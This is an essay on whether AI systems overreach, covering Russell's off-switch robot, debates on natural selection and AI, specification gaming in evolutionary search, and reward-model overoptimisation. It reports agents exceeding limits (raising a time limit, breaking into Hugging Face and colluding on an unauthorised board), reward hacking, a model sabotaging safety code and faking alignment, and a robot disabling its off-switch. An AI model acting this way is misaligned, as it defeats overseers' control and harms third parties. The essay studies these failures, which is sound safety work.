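In 2019, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, argued in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* that people overestimate the danger of an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with the desire to dominate. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and apply knowledge in pursuit of a goal, but it doesn't supply the goal. Animals have a survival instinct because natural selection favoured those that had one. AI systems didn't evolve that way, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

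Zador and LeCun support this with examples from other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, and orangutans live largely alone. Males of both species sometimes fight. Zador and LeCun conclude that dominance-seeking is more closely related to testosterone than to intelligence. These examples show that an intelligent animal need not seek dominance. But Zador and LeCun also explain that male elephants fight because only the strongest can mate with receptive females. That is compatible with the instrumental view that an agent seeks dominance when doing so helps it get something else.

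The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied to LeCun in an online discussion of the article by describing a simple decision problem in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off before it succeeds, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Russell said that the robot will necessarily press the button as part of the optimal solution, however small the chance of being switched off, and that it needs no hatred, survival instinct or desire for power to do so.

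The arithmetic is straightforward. Let the coffee be worth 1 and let $q$ be the probability that the human switches the robot off first. The robot expects $1-q$ if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses it, so it gains $q$ by pressing. Russell's "however small" assumes that pressing the button costs nothing. If it costs the robot an amount $c$ in time or lost reward, pressing is worthwhile only when

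$$q > c.$$

With a 1 percent chance of being switched off, a cost of 0.02 is enough to make the robot leave the human alone.

LeCun responded partly along these lines. He said that the robot would have no reason to preserve itself once it had delivered the coffee, and that only someone "unbelievably stupid" would give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. He also said that if it did misbehave, designers could add more terms to the objective, much as laws and education shape human behaviour.

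Russell's example refutes the claim that a system without a survival instinct has no reason to resist being switched off. LeCun is right that a limited task limits the problem, since fetching coffee gives a robot no reason to accumulate power for years. His proposal to add safeguards is less convincing, because a penalty of 0.02 for pressing the button does not stop the robot from locking the door, which would also prevent the human from reaching the switch. The designer also has to foresee that the robot might lock the door or, as LeCun expects, learn from experience what to forbid.

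### What natural selection predicts

Zador and LeCun's argument relies on AI systems not having evolved. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, disputes this in a 2023 paper. He applies the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, they pass on their differences, and some differences help them survive and reproduce. Hendrycks argues that AI development meets all three, because companies produce varied systems, base new ones on old ones, and abandon those that lose in the market. He expects competition to produce selfish and power-seeking AI, because natural selection tends to produce selfish creatures.

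The philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. The conditions can be met regardless of who or what does the selecting. Dogs vary, inherit traits and reproduce at different rates, yet breeders have made many of them docile by preventing aggressive animals from breeding. Blind selection tends to produce selfishness. In blind selection, organisms control their own reproduction, and those that look after themselves leave more offspring. AI systems are more like domesticated animals, because people decide which ones to develop, copy and release.

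They argue that competition between companies need not change this if customers and regulators reward safety, and point out that aviation became much safer in a competitive market. They acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, because it has many more uses and its developers understand much less about how it works.

Boudry and Friederich's argument is a persuasive reply to Hendrycks, but it offers limited reassurance about overreach. Almost all the exploits in evolutionary search arose under guided selection. Sims decided what counted as success for his creatures and controlled which ones reproduced, which is domestication by Boudry and Friederich's criterion, yet he still got towers that fell over. As Darwin noted in a passage they quote, a breeder can select only for what is observable, and a system may have other traits that help it score well. They recognise that "domesticated"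 does not mean "safe", and mention crop-breeding experiments that produced poisonous potatoes.

Boudry and Friederich also consider a system that understands how people are selecting it and hides its real aims. They answer that such a system must already be selfish to have a motive for hiding, so the argument assumes what it is supposed to explain. Wilke's organisms are a partial counterexample, because they evolved to evade a test without any prior motive. But those organisms copied themselves and competed for space, so they were under something close to blind selection. The experiment therefore also fits a warning that Boudry and Friederich share with Hendrycks, that AI systems could become very dangerous if they "go feral", meaning they copy themselves without human supervision and compete for resources.

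Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), also by Boudry, describes a similar distinction in a recent paper by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels. They contrast "breeder" scenarios, in which people control selection and reproduction, with "ecosystem" scenarios, in which nobody does. They think AI capable of evolving could be dangerous well before it reached human-level intelligence. Boudry considers that situation further off than they do.

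None of this settles whether instrumental convergence is true. Boudry and Friederich leave it outside the scope of their paper, and a system could have instrumental reasons to take resources whether or not it evolved. The two also differ about the remaining danger. In a summary of the paper, also called *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry (2025) writes that Friederich is now less worried about evolution producing selfish AI but still worried about other routes to disaster. Boudry doubts that advanced AI must have goals of its own. In the *Quillette* essay, he objects that instrumental convergence rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected.

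### Three recent cases

Evidence from language-model agents is more relevant to overreach than evidence from circuits, because these agents can plan to some extent and take a wide range of actions. Three recent cases are often relevant to the debate, but they don't all involve the same behaviour.

The AI Scientist, a system that Sakana AI and its university partners presented in 2024, uses language models to propose machine-learning experiments, write the code, run it and write up the results. According to *The AI Scientist* (2024), when some experiments exceeded the time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. In one case it changed the limit from two hours to four. This is a minor example of overreach. It isn't reward hacking, because the extra time would have gone into completing the experiment, which is what the researchers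 wanted.

It is less clear whether the system recognised the limit as a restriction. The limit was a number in code that the system was allowed to edit, and human programmers often raise such numbers when a job runs too long. Two other incidents are weaker evidence. In one run, the system wrote code that relaunched itself repeatedly until someone had to intervene. The developers told Dharna and colleagues that relaunching was one of the system's "sneaky ways" to run for longer, but the script kept calling itself and crashed. In another run, the system saved its progress so often that it filled nearly a terabyte of storage. Both incidents used a lot of resources without helping the system reach its goal, so they look more like programming errors than overreach.

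An independent test also suggests caution about how much planning to attribute to the AI Scientist. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025) reports that the system failed to carry out five of twelve research ideas because of coding errors, and often cycled through faulty versions of the same code. In one experiment that was supposed to compare four settings, it used the same setting throughout. Such a system could still find a time limit and raise it, since that takes a single edit.

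Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) describes a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks during training and then also misbehaved in quite different situations. It sometimes sabotaged code for AI safety research, cooperated with people who had harmful aims, and pretended to share its developers' goals. When the training instructions permitted cheating, the model still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared.

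The cheating was reward hacking. The sabotage doesn't fit the definition of overreach, because the model was undermining its task rather than pursuing it too far. It also seems unlikely that the model had worked out that sabotage would serve some further goal, since changing how the instructions described cheating largely prevented the sabotage. Anthropic's explanation is that the model had come to associate cheating with being a badly behaved system in general. If that is right, reward hacking can lead to worse behaviour without instrumental convergence. This process has no parallel in evolutionary search, because a circuit doesn't interpret its own behaviour.

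The third case is much more serious. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In its August 2026 investigation, METR reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that they were mainly trying to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than steal the answers.

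The agents clearly overreached. They crossed the boundaries of the test, communicated without permission and entered the systems of a company that had not agreed to take part. They also obtained access and pooled their efforts, both of which would help with many goals. Whether this was also reward hacking depends on what they would have done with the information. An agent could use knowledge of how a scorer works to fool it, or only to learn what counts as success. The agents' focus on the scorer makes the first possibility hard to dismiss.

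Of the three cases, this incident best supports the claim that the means a system finds in a rich environment will include gaining access and removing limits. But the agents were in a test that called for hacking, so they were already trying to break into computers, and their mistake was about where to stop. It doesn't follow that an agent with an ordinary office task would turn to hacking. Around 500 of the 1,200 agents did not join the attack, though we can't tell from the count alone whether they held back or never had the chance.

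## Does repeated experimentation teach designers to foresee these failures?

LeCun responded to Russell's coffee robot example by saying that designers could add terms to the robot's objective if it misbehaved. This works only if they see the misbehaviour first or have learned enough from earlier cases to forbid it in advance. Experience seems to teach designers that something will go wrong, and it can teach them which kinds of failure are common. There is much weaker evidence that it lets them predict a particular exploit before the first run.

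### What a designer might foresee

Before a search, a designer could predict that it will find some exploit, a certain kind of exploit, or one specific exploit. Two people can disagree about whether experience helps simply because they have different kinds of prediction in mind.

| Prediction | What would show that experience teaches it | What the designer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The search will find some exploit | Experienced designers expect trouble more often than novices, and are right to | Inspect the results before trusting the score, and allow time for repairs |
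| It will find an exploit of a certain kind, such as earning the same reward repeatedly | Designers write down likely kinds before the run, and their lists get more accurate as they gain experience | Rule out the whole kind, if a general remedy exists |
| It will find one particular exploit, such as circling in a lagoon | Designers describe the exploit before the run, without a long list of wrong guesses | Close the loophole before the first run |

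Wrong guesses matter because anyone can foresee an exploit by listing enough possibilities. A designer who lists 100 exploits and gets one right is a poor forecaster, although the list may still be useful if each item takes a minute to check. Someone who always predicts an exploit will never miss one, so a designer's predictions are informative only if the designer sometimes predicts that no exploit will occur and is right about that too.

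A fair test would collect these predictions before the run, since hindsight bias makes people's memories of what they expected unreliable. The anecdote collections can't serve as such a test because when a designer foresees an exploit and closes the loophole, nothing surprising happens and nobody submits a story. The collections can show that experienced people miss exploits, but not how many they catch.

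### A 2013 argument about testing

In October 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the safety of advanced AI, discussed its strategy with Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student in computer science, and Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser represented MIRI. MIRI (2014) published a list of the participants' disagreements. Several are about how much designers can learn by watching a system behave well, though none is about evolutionary search.

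Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) is an edited and partly paraphrased transcript. In it, Yudkowsky said he would be nervous about a system that mutates policies, runs them in simulation and picks the one that worked best the last thousand times. This is a fair description of an evolutionary algorithm. He objected that 10,000 trials in simulation followed by one in the real world are not "an independent draw from the same relevant distribution".

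He contrasted this with drawing from a barrel whose contents don't change. After 1,000 trials without a failure, he would trust the next one to have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. This agrees with a standard result in probability. If every failure rate seemed equally likely at the start, then after $n$ trials without a failure, the chance that the next one fails is

$$\frac{1}{n+2},$$

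or 1 in 1,002 after 1,000 trials. The formula doesn't apply if the next trial comes from a different barrel.

Yudkowsky's example was an AI that aims to produce smiles but can at first do so only by making people happy. Its programmers could watch it make people happy 10,000 times without learning what its goal was. Once it could produce smiling faces directly, it would stop making people happy. Steinhardt and Amodei found this kind of failure implausible. Steinhardt argued that the world changes all the time, so a system that couldn't cope with change would not have got that far. Amodei thought an AI able to make people smile would need a detailed model of what causes smiles, and that it would be strange for programmers to give such a system such a brittle goal. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would understand the difference between smiles and happiness, and that the programmers would be the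 ones who misunderstood.

Karnofsky expected designers to have many opportunities for testing and discovery that did not exist in 2013. He thought the right laboratory for such problems was one "where you're able to poke your AI". Yudkowsky didn't deny that people can learn from failures. He said he would be much more optimistic if AI disasters were going to get bigger gradually, but he didn't expect that, for reasons that depend on what happens as systems become more capable.

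The evolved radio partly supports both sides. As Yudkowsky would predict, Bird and Layzell couldn't tell from good scores what the search had selected for, since a circuit only had to look steady for two milliseconds. But when they examined the circuits with an oscilloscope, as Karnofsky would recommend, they found the problem.

*MIRI's Approach* uses the same experiment to argue that extensive testing is "essential, but not sufficient". A virtual board with every feature the researchers considered relevant would have left out the ability of circuit tracks to carry radio signals, so no amount of testing on it would have revealed the exploit. The essay concludes that designers also need to understand how the search works and why they should expect all its solutions to be satisfactory. The argument about the virtual board is sound, but experiments can still reveal such exploits, as tests on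 the real board did.

Bird and Layzell's precaution against mains hum is more relevant to foresight. They had foreseen that a circuit might use a stray signal, and had named one example, but they did not anticipate the radio waves from the computers in the same laboratory.

### What happened after each fix

Charles Ofria ran a test that Wilke and colleagues' digital organisms evolved to evade, and he had to repair it twice. According to Lehman and colleagues, the organisms could recognise the original test because it always used the same inputs.

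Ofria first tried to fix this by drawing the test inputs at random from the same distribution that organisms experienced in the main population. This helped, but replication rates continued to rise. Organisms replicated faster if they performed certain computational tasks, and they had evolved to perform these tasks at random, only some of the time. An organism that performs such a task with probability $p$ has a $1-p$ chance of looking slow in the test and therefore passing. It fails if it always performs the task and gains nothing if it never does. With $p$ at one half, it has an even chance of passing and then benefits from the task half the time. The system tested only new mutants, so exact copies of an organism that had passed presumably did not have to pass again.

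The second repair worked. Ofria tracked replication rates along each line of descent and eliminated, in real time, any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors, so an organism could no longer gain anything by passing a single test.

After the first exploit, Ofria had good reason to expect more trouble from the test. His repair should have defeated any organism that relied on recognising the test, as the first exploit had, but the next exploit didn't require the organisms to recognise it.

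The hide-and-seek researchers also faced more than one exploit. Their hiders first learned to carry a wall away across an endless playground. Dharna and colleagues report that the researchers enclosed the playground and penalised agents for how far they went outside it, presumably in case the walls failed. The agents then developed many strategies the researchers had hoped for, such as blocking doorways and climbing ramps.

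The agents also found more bugs. The hiders got rid of ramps by pushing them through the new outer wall. The penalty didn't prevent this, because it applied only to agents outside the playground, not to objects. This exploit depended on the first repair, since the endless playground had no wall to push a ramp through. The seekers learned to climb from a ramp onto a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter, which was possible because the simulator let an agent push itself along even when it wasn't on the ground. The researchers wrote afterwards that agents quite often find unintended ways to exploit an environment or its physics. That general expectation is useful, but they could not have predicted the box exploit from it.

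The StarCraft agents had two exploits, but it isn't clear which came first. In one version of the combat simulation, the researchers rewarded agents for damaging an enemy's health or shield. Some enemy units can regenerate their shields, so the agents let the shields recover and attacked again. For example, if a unit has 100 health points and 50 shield points, killing it immediately earns 150 points, but stripping its shield four extra times first earns 350. In the other exploit, the agents walked out of the area where they had control and let the game's own program win the battle.

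Dharna and colleagues write that the agents broke the simulator after the researchers had patched the shield exploit. But they also quote one of the researchers, Jakob Foerster, who says that the agents left the control area in "the first experiments", which did not use the extra rewards for damage. So the two exploits aren't evidence that patching one led to the other. They do show that two ways of rewarding the same task can have quite different weaknesses.

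A clearer example of a failed repair comes from Peter Krčah, who built on Sims's work and published his results in 2008. He wanted simulated creatures to jump, and scored them on the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but sometimes a run produced a tall tower that scored well without moving. Krčah then changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground, so a motionless tower would score almost nothing.

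Some creatures then scored nearly ten times as well as before. They had a heavy "head" on top of a long pole. They kicked off and fell head first, which swung the foot of the pole into the air. On this measure, a 70-centimetre pole that ends upside down scores about ten times as much as a creature that jumps 7 centimetres. Lehman and colleagues report that the result surprised Krčah until he watched the creatures move.

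Subject-matter experts can have the same difficulty. William Punch worked with physicists looking for new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and they supplied a well-tested model of the forces between atoms as the fitness function. The search placed every atom at the same point. The physicists corrected the model, but the next results broke a different physical law, and they then ended the collaboration. In their work with carbon, they had presumably never needed to consider what the model would do with an arrangement that no physicist would propose.

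In other cases a single repair was enough. Kai Olav Ellefsen and colleagues evolved small neural networks that were supposed to learn which objects were edible. Food and poison always alternated, so the networks performed well by reversing their last choice and ignoring most of what they sensed. The researchers solved the problem by shuffling the order. In the video game NERO, a little-known bug in the game engine let evolved robots wiggle up walls they were supposed to walk around. After the developers fixed the bug, the robots walked around the walls. The agent that watched flowers in *Pokémon Red* also needed only one change.

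No one can use these cases to estimate how many repairs a typical project needs. Stories with several exploits are more entertaining, so people are more likely to report long sequences of repairs. Researchers also usually publish projects that they eventually got to work, so sequences that ended in failure are underrepresented.

### Do the same kinds of exploit recur?

Experience can teach designers more than wariness, because several of the exploits resemble earlier ones closely enough that someone who knew the earlier case could have asked the right question.

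| Later exploit | Earlier case | Question the earlier case suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Krčah's creatures swung the foot of a pole into the air (2008) | Sims's creatures were towers that fell over (1994) | What can a tall body score by falling? |
| StarCraft agents waited for enemy shields to recover (2019) | The CoastRunners boat circled targets that reappeared (2016) | Can the agent earn the same reward twice? |
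| StarCraft agents handed control to the game's own program (2019) | None as close | None in particular |
| FunSearch programs replaced the stored answer (2023) | A GenProg program deleted the stored answers (2010) | Can a candidate reach the material used to check it? |
| The *Pokémon* agent watched moving water and flowers (2024) | The "noisy TV" problem, in which random images hold a curious agent's attention (2017) | Does random movement count as something new? |

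These matches are easier to see once both exploits are known. In 2019, a StarCraft researcher could have asked many questions besides "can the agent earn the same reward twice?" Still, that question is short and its answer can be checked, and the boat example had already made it famous.

The table can be read as evidence for or against learning. The same kinds of failure recur, so there is something to learn, but competent people kept running into them after others had described them. Many designers may still have learned from the boat and closed similar loopholes, leaving them no failure to report.

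A designer may also foresee a problem but have no better objective to use. In the dungeon game NetHack, the player wins by retrieving an amulet and escaping with it. Agents do this so rarely that one rewarded only for winning would learn nothing, so researchers commonly train agents on the game's score. Dharna and colleagues report that in a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters repeatedly. A designer who had predicted this would still have needed to reward something other than winning.

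Understanding why an exploit works should help people recognise it in a new setting. In genetic programming, which evolves computer programs, for example, programs kept growing until they severely slowed the search, and most of the extra code did nothing. Researchers eventually worked out that the search favours useless code, even though it does not improve a program's score, because it protects the program's offspring from damaging changes. If a program has 10 instructions that matter and 10 that don't, half of all single random changes hit one that matters. With 90 useless instructions, only a tenth do.

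This explanation applies beyond padded programs. Wherever most changes are harmful, selection can favour candidates that change less. Researchers had published this explanation by the mid-1990s. But when a closely related experiment, published in 2008, let digital organisms evolve their own mutation rate, the accepted wisdom was still that this would improve the results. Lehman and colleagues report that evolution instead turned mutation off entirely, which helped in the short term but prevented the population from adapting later.

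### What practitioners say about their own foresight

Lehman is pessimistic about foresight. He writes that an intuitive fitness function first leads to undesirable results that are "understandable only in hindsight", and that fixing the function may then lead to a different exploit. He also thinks people are habitually overconfident about their ability to design incentives.

His support for the claim about overconfidence comes mainly from outside computing. For example, a French colonial programme in Hanoi tried to exterminate rats by paying people for rat tails, and people began farming rats. This shows that officials can overlook an obvious loophole, but it is little evidence about whether practice helps, because the officials were not running a hundred such programmes and comparing the results. The example could even help designers who remember it to ask whether an agent could produce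 what it is rewarded for removing, as Lehman's office-cleaning robot does when it makes new messes.

Lehman and colleagues are more positive about the value of experience. They say that experienced researchers develop better intuitions about how evolution works, and they suggest digital evolution as training for people who want to learn about incentives. But they add that even these researchers sometimes get comical results when they first explore a new simulation or experiment.

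Dharna and colleagues say that experienced developers expect loopholes, and advise testing new objectives repeatedly and distrusting them "even after extensive experimentation". If developers could reliably predict specific exploits, a thoroughly tested objective would deserve more trust than this advice allows.

These accounts are compatible, because a researcher can have better intuitions than a beginner about which parts of a simulation are risky and still recognise most exploits only after seeing them. The accounts are not independent, since Joel Lehman is an author of all three works. All three also draw attention to surprising failures, so their authors had more reason to describe missed exploits than successful predictions. The works are good evidence that experienced people continue to be surprised, but weaker evidence about how much less often they are surprised than beginners.

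Sometimes researchers can't fully explain an exploit even after they have seen it. PAIRED, a training method that Michael Dennis and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses one network to create challenges for two others and rewards it when one of them, its ally, outperforms the other. The researchers tried PAIRED on a simulated robot, where the first network could change the resistance of a joint while the robot moved. That network appeared to tell the other two apart, making the task easier for its ally and much harder for the other.

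According to Dharna and colleagues, the researchers never fully worked out the mechanism. The players may have begun to move in different ways, so that the challenge-maker could identify each from its current position. Its ally may even have learned to return to positions that the challenge-maker could recognise. A designer can learn from this that networks with shared incentives may collude, but without the mechanism, it is harder to know which details of the next system would allow collusion.

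### When does experience train intuition?

People learn to predict well when similar situations recur and they soon find out whether they were right. Both conditions hold for a weather forecaster who predicts each evening whether it will rain. They hold only partly for designers of objectives, and more for some predictions than for others.

The same kinds of exploit recur across tasks, but a particular exploit often depends on a detail of one program. The hide-and-seek agents could ride boxes because of how their simulator applied forces. Cheney's soft robots shrank because of a rule his simulator used to choose its time steps. Someone who has used one simulator for years may know many of its flaws, but a new simulator has different ones. This fits the observation that experienced researchers still get comical results in new simulations.

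Feedback is fast in a simulated search, but it can be misleading. The score is the objective itself, so it rises when the search finds an exploit. Foerster recalls that the StarCraft rewards were rising and that his team thought training was going as planned until they looked at what the agents were doing. A designer who looks only at the score gets false confirmation each time. On one set of cybersecurity puzzles, for instance, earlier audits had found cheating in 0.3 to 3.4 percent of the runs they examined. Kouremetis and colleagues found it in 37.1 percent of successful runs that had no instruction against cheating, partly because they looked for more kinds of it.

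Even careful designers get little feedback about their false alarms. If they block an exploit they imagined, they don't find out whether the search would have used it. The hide-and-seek team added both walls and a penalty, so they could not tell from the result whether the penalty was necessary. A designer could find out by running the search again without the precaution, but few would spend the time once the system works.

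Each laboratory also has to learn mostly from its own mistakes, because papers seldom mention failed objectives. One reason, as Lehman notes, is that people can see these as the experimenter's own failure. The two collections of anecdotes help researchers learn from one another, particularly those who have never run an evolutionary algorithm.

Opinions differ somewhat on whether designers need a special habit of attacking their own ideas. In the 2013 conversation, Yudkowsky said that novices who proposed ideas for safe AI didn't seem to ask what could go wrong with them. According to MIRI's summary, Steinhardt and Karnofsky answered that this is not true of more developed fields, and that attacking one's own ideas isn't necessarily essential to research compared with other skills. Lehman and colleagues' advice about objectives is closer to Yudkowsky's view. They recommend that designers adopt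 an adversarial mindset and look for ways an agent could exploit seemingly harmless design decisions.

### Testing an objective before trusting it

A designer who can't predict the specific exploit can still test for common kinds. The simplest test is to write a few bad solutions by hand and score them before the search begins. When Osei did this for her cleaning robot, covering dirt scored nearly the same as removing it, which showed that the sensor could not distinguish the two.

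Krčah's experiment shows that such a test can reveal some flaws but miss others. If he had scored a motionless tower at the start, he would have discovered the flaw in his first measure immediately. But his second measure would have passed the same test, because the lowest block of a motionless tower stays on the ground. To find the flaw in that measure, he would have had to think of testing a tower that falls over.

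The cases suggest several questions that a designer could ask about almost any objective:

- What does a candidate score if it does nothing, or returns nothing?
- Can it earn the same reward twice, or create the problem it earns reward for solving?
- Does the test differ from normal use in any way a candidate could respond to?
- Can a candidate change the scoring program, the stored answers or the simulator's settings?
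- What happens at extreme sizes, distances and forces?

Asking these questions could have caught GenProg's empty list, the regenerating shields, Ofria's fixed test inputs, the deleted answers and Feldt's overflow. The questions come from those cases, though, so this isn't an independent test of whether they work. Asking them would probably not have caught the camera trick with the robotic claw or the agents that handed control to StarCraft's own program.

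Designers can also use search to find the failures. Lehman suggests that evolutionary methods, which are good at producing variety, could generate situations in which to test a trained system. He cites work by Heather Goldsby and Betty Cheng that used an evolutionary search for novel behaviour to probe a robot's navigation system and the controls for a car's door locks. Such a search can find problems that nobody predicted, but only in the environment it searches, so a search on a virtual circuit board would still have missed the radio.

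Designers can also run the system, see what it does and fix whatever is wrong. This requires no foresight, and it often works. Lehman and colleagues report that changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviour eventually solved all the GenProg problems they describe. After Sims patched the bugs in his simulated physics, including one that threw creatures into the air when two corners of their bodies touched, he got many interesting ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics. Cheney's team raised the minimum size of a robot, increased the damping when it touched the ground and adjusted the time steps, all at once.

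In simulation, a failure with this method wastes little more than time and computing power. Lehman points out that the method is much less suitable for a system that learns among people, because even the early versions of its fitness function must be good enough not to cause harm.

It also leaves the designer unsure when to stop. Suppose a set-up contains 10 exploits that each have a 20 percent chance of appearing in a run, and another 50 that each have a 1 in 1,000 chance. The first run has about a 10 percent chance of being free of exploits. Once the designer has found and fixed the 10 common ones, each run has a 95 percent chance of being clean, and the next ten runs have a 61 percent chance of all being clean. The designer might reasonably conclude that the objective is sound, although 50 exploits remain. That may be acceptable for a simulated walker that runs ten more times, but if the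 same system ran 1,000 times in the real world, it would produce about 50 failures.

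## Do lessons learned on weaker systems hold for stronger ones?

Designers who have patched an objective after watching one system often reuse it to train a stronger one. Whether the earlier lessons still hold depends on what the designer wants to predict. Researchers have had some success predicting how much quality is lost when a system optimizes a proxy, because the loss tends to follow a regular curve. But the curve can't be used to predict which exploit will appear, and in several experiments agents switched quite suddenly to an exploit once they were capable enough to use it.

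### How far will a proxy mislead?

Companies that train chatbots often ask people to choose the better of two answers, and use the choices to train a reward model, a neural network that predicts which answer a person would prefer. They then train the chatbot to score highly on the reward model, which is only a proxy for what people want. Overoptimisation means pushing a proxy so far that the intended quality stops improving or gets worse.

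Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Having people judge the answers at every stage would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable weights) stood in for them. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team used most of these labels to train smaller proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They could then optimise a proxy and check the gold model's score, which they treated as the true score, at any point.

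The experiments optimised the proxy's score in two ways. In best-of-$n$ selection, the language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself to raise the score.

To measure how far optimisation had moved the language model from its starting point, the team used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the starting model gives an answer $y$ with probability $\pi_0(y)$ and the optimised model gives it with probability $\pi(y)$, the divergence is

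$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

The divergence is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability. If the optimised model always gives an answer that the starting model gave one time in 100, the divergence is $\log 100$, or about 4.6. For best-of-$n$ selection, the team used the formula $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which comes to 5.9 when $n$ is 1,000.

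Let $d$ be the square root of this divergence. The team found that the true score $R$, measured from the starting model's average, closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\text{and}\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants that they fitted separately for each method. The $a$ term dominates at first, so the score rises, but the $b$ term grows faster and eventually pulls it down. They attribute $b$ mostly to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, because optimisation produces answers less and less like those the proxy learned from. Larger proxies had a smaller $b$.

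For example, in best-of-$n$ selection with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, the slope of the curve is $a - 2bd$. It reaches zero at $d = a/2b = 2.5$, where the true score is $2.5 \times (1 - 0.5) = 1.25$.

| Answers to choose from | $d$ | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 1.02 |

In this example, picking the proxy's favourite from a million answers gives a worse result than picking it from 100.

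The team chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, but before running the experiment with 60,000. The formula predicted the new results well. The anecdotes about designers' foresight don't include predictions made before a run.

A comparison of language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters was also encouraging. When both were optimized against the same proxy, the divergence at which the true score peaked and the gap between proxy and true scores were almost the same. If this held generally, a designer could find a safe stopping point on a small model and use it for a larger one. But the team compared only two sizes. Reinforcement learning also required far more divergence than best-of-$n$ selection for the same improvement, so a stopping point found with one method would be wrong for the other.

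### Later tests of the curves

Some newer methods, called direct alignment algorithms, train a language model on preference data without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods, using GPT-4's judgements of the answers in place of the true score. A quadratic in $d$, the form of the best-of-$n$ curve, fitted about as well. The data support a score that rises and then falls, but don't show which formula is right.

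In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how the best attainable score depends on the amount of preference data. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and varied the number of comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000. The highest true score rose roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$.

This growth is very slow. If the gain were proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, would raise the gain by about 40 percent. Another 500-fold increase would add only 22 percent. Aouad and colleagues derive the same form from a simple model in which each answer's quality is an independent draw from a bell curve and the designer picks a good answer using pairwise comparisons. They also conclude that the permitted divergence should grow in step with $\log M$,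 because a smaller divergence wastes some of the data and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

The formula held for all three proxy sizes, and it also held when random noise reversed about a third of the labels. But for the smallest proxy, a plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well. Aouad and colleagues used best-of-$n$ selection and a calculation of what ideal reinforcement learning would produce. They did not train a language model against the proxy or use human labels.

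The regularity has therefore held with different models and a much larger gold model, but all three studies used a neural network in place of people. With people, any difference between what they choose and what they want would add error, as when evaluators approved of a robotic claw that only appeared to grasp an object. Gao and colleagues also warn that their curves "may break down" for stronger systems. Their language models weren't capable enough to actively manipulate the reward model, but the researchers think later models could be.

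### When agents suddenly change their behaviour

Gao and colleagues' curves are smooth, but a designer who watches a single task may see an abrupt change. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) deliberately wrote nine flawed proxies for four simulations in which they knew the true reward. Some proxies gave the right considerations the wrong weights, some measured the wrong quantity, and one measured traffic only near a junction. They trained agents of different strengths, mainly by enlarging the neural network by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulation.

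| Simulation | What the agent controls | Flawed proxies | True reward fell in larger agents | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | Self-driving cars among human drivers | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Epidemic | Social-distancing rules | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| *Riverraid*, an Atari game | A plane flying over a river | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Diabetes | Insulin doses | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In one traffic task, a self-driving car had to join a highway from a ramp. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Agents with small networks merged, which slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped the car on the ramp and left it there.

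A made-up example shows why this raised the reward. Suppose 20 cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If it merges, all 21 travel at 27 metres per second. If it waits, the other 20 travel at 30 metres per second and the average speed of all 21 is 28.6, so waiting earns more. But over 2.7 kilometres, everyone takes 100 seconds if the car merges. If it waits, 20 drivers take 90 seconds, but the average rises to 114 seconds even if the last driver gets through in ten minutes.

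Someone who tested only small networks would have seen the car merge and might have concluded that speed was a good enough measure. Checking whether the proxy and the true reward usually rose together would not have reliably caught the problem either. Pan and colleagues found a positive correlation in most of their tasks, including some in which larger agents did worse on the true reward.

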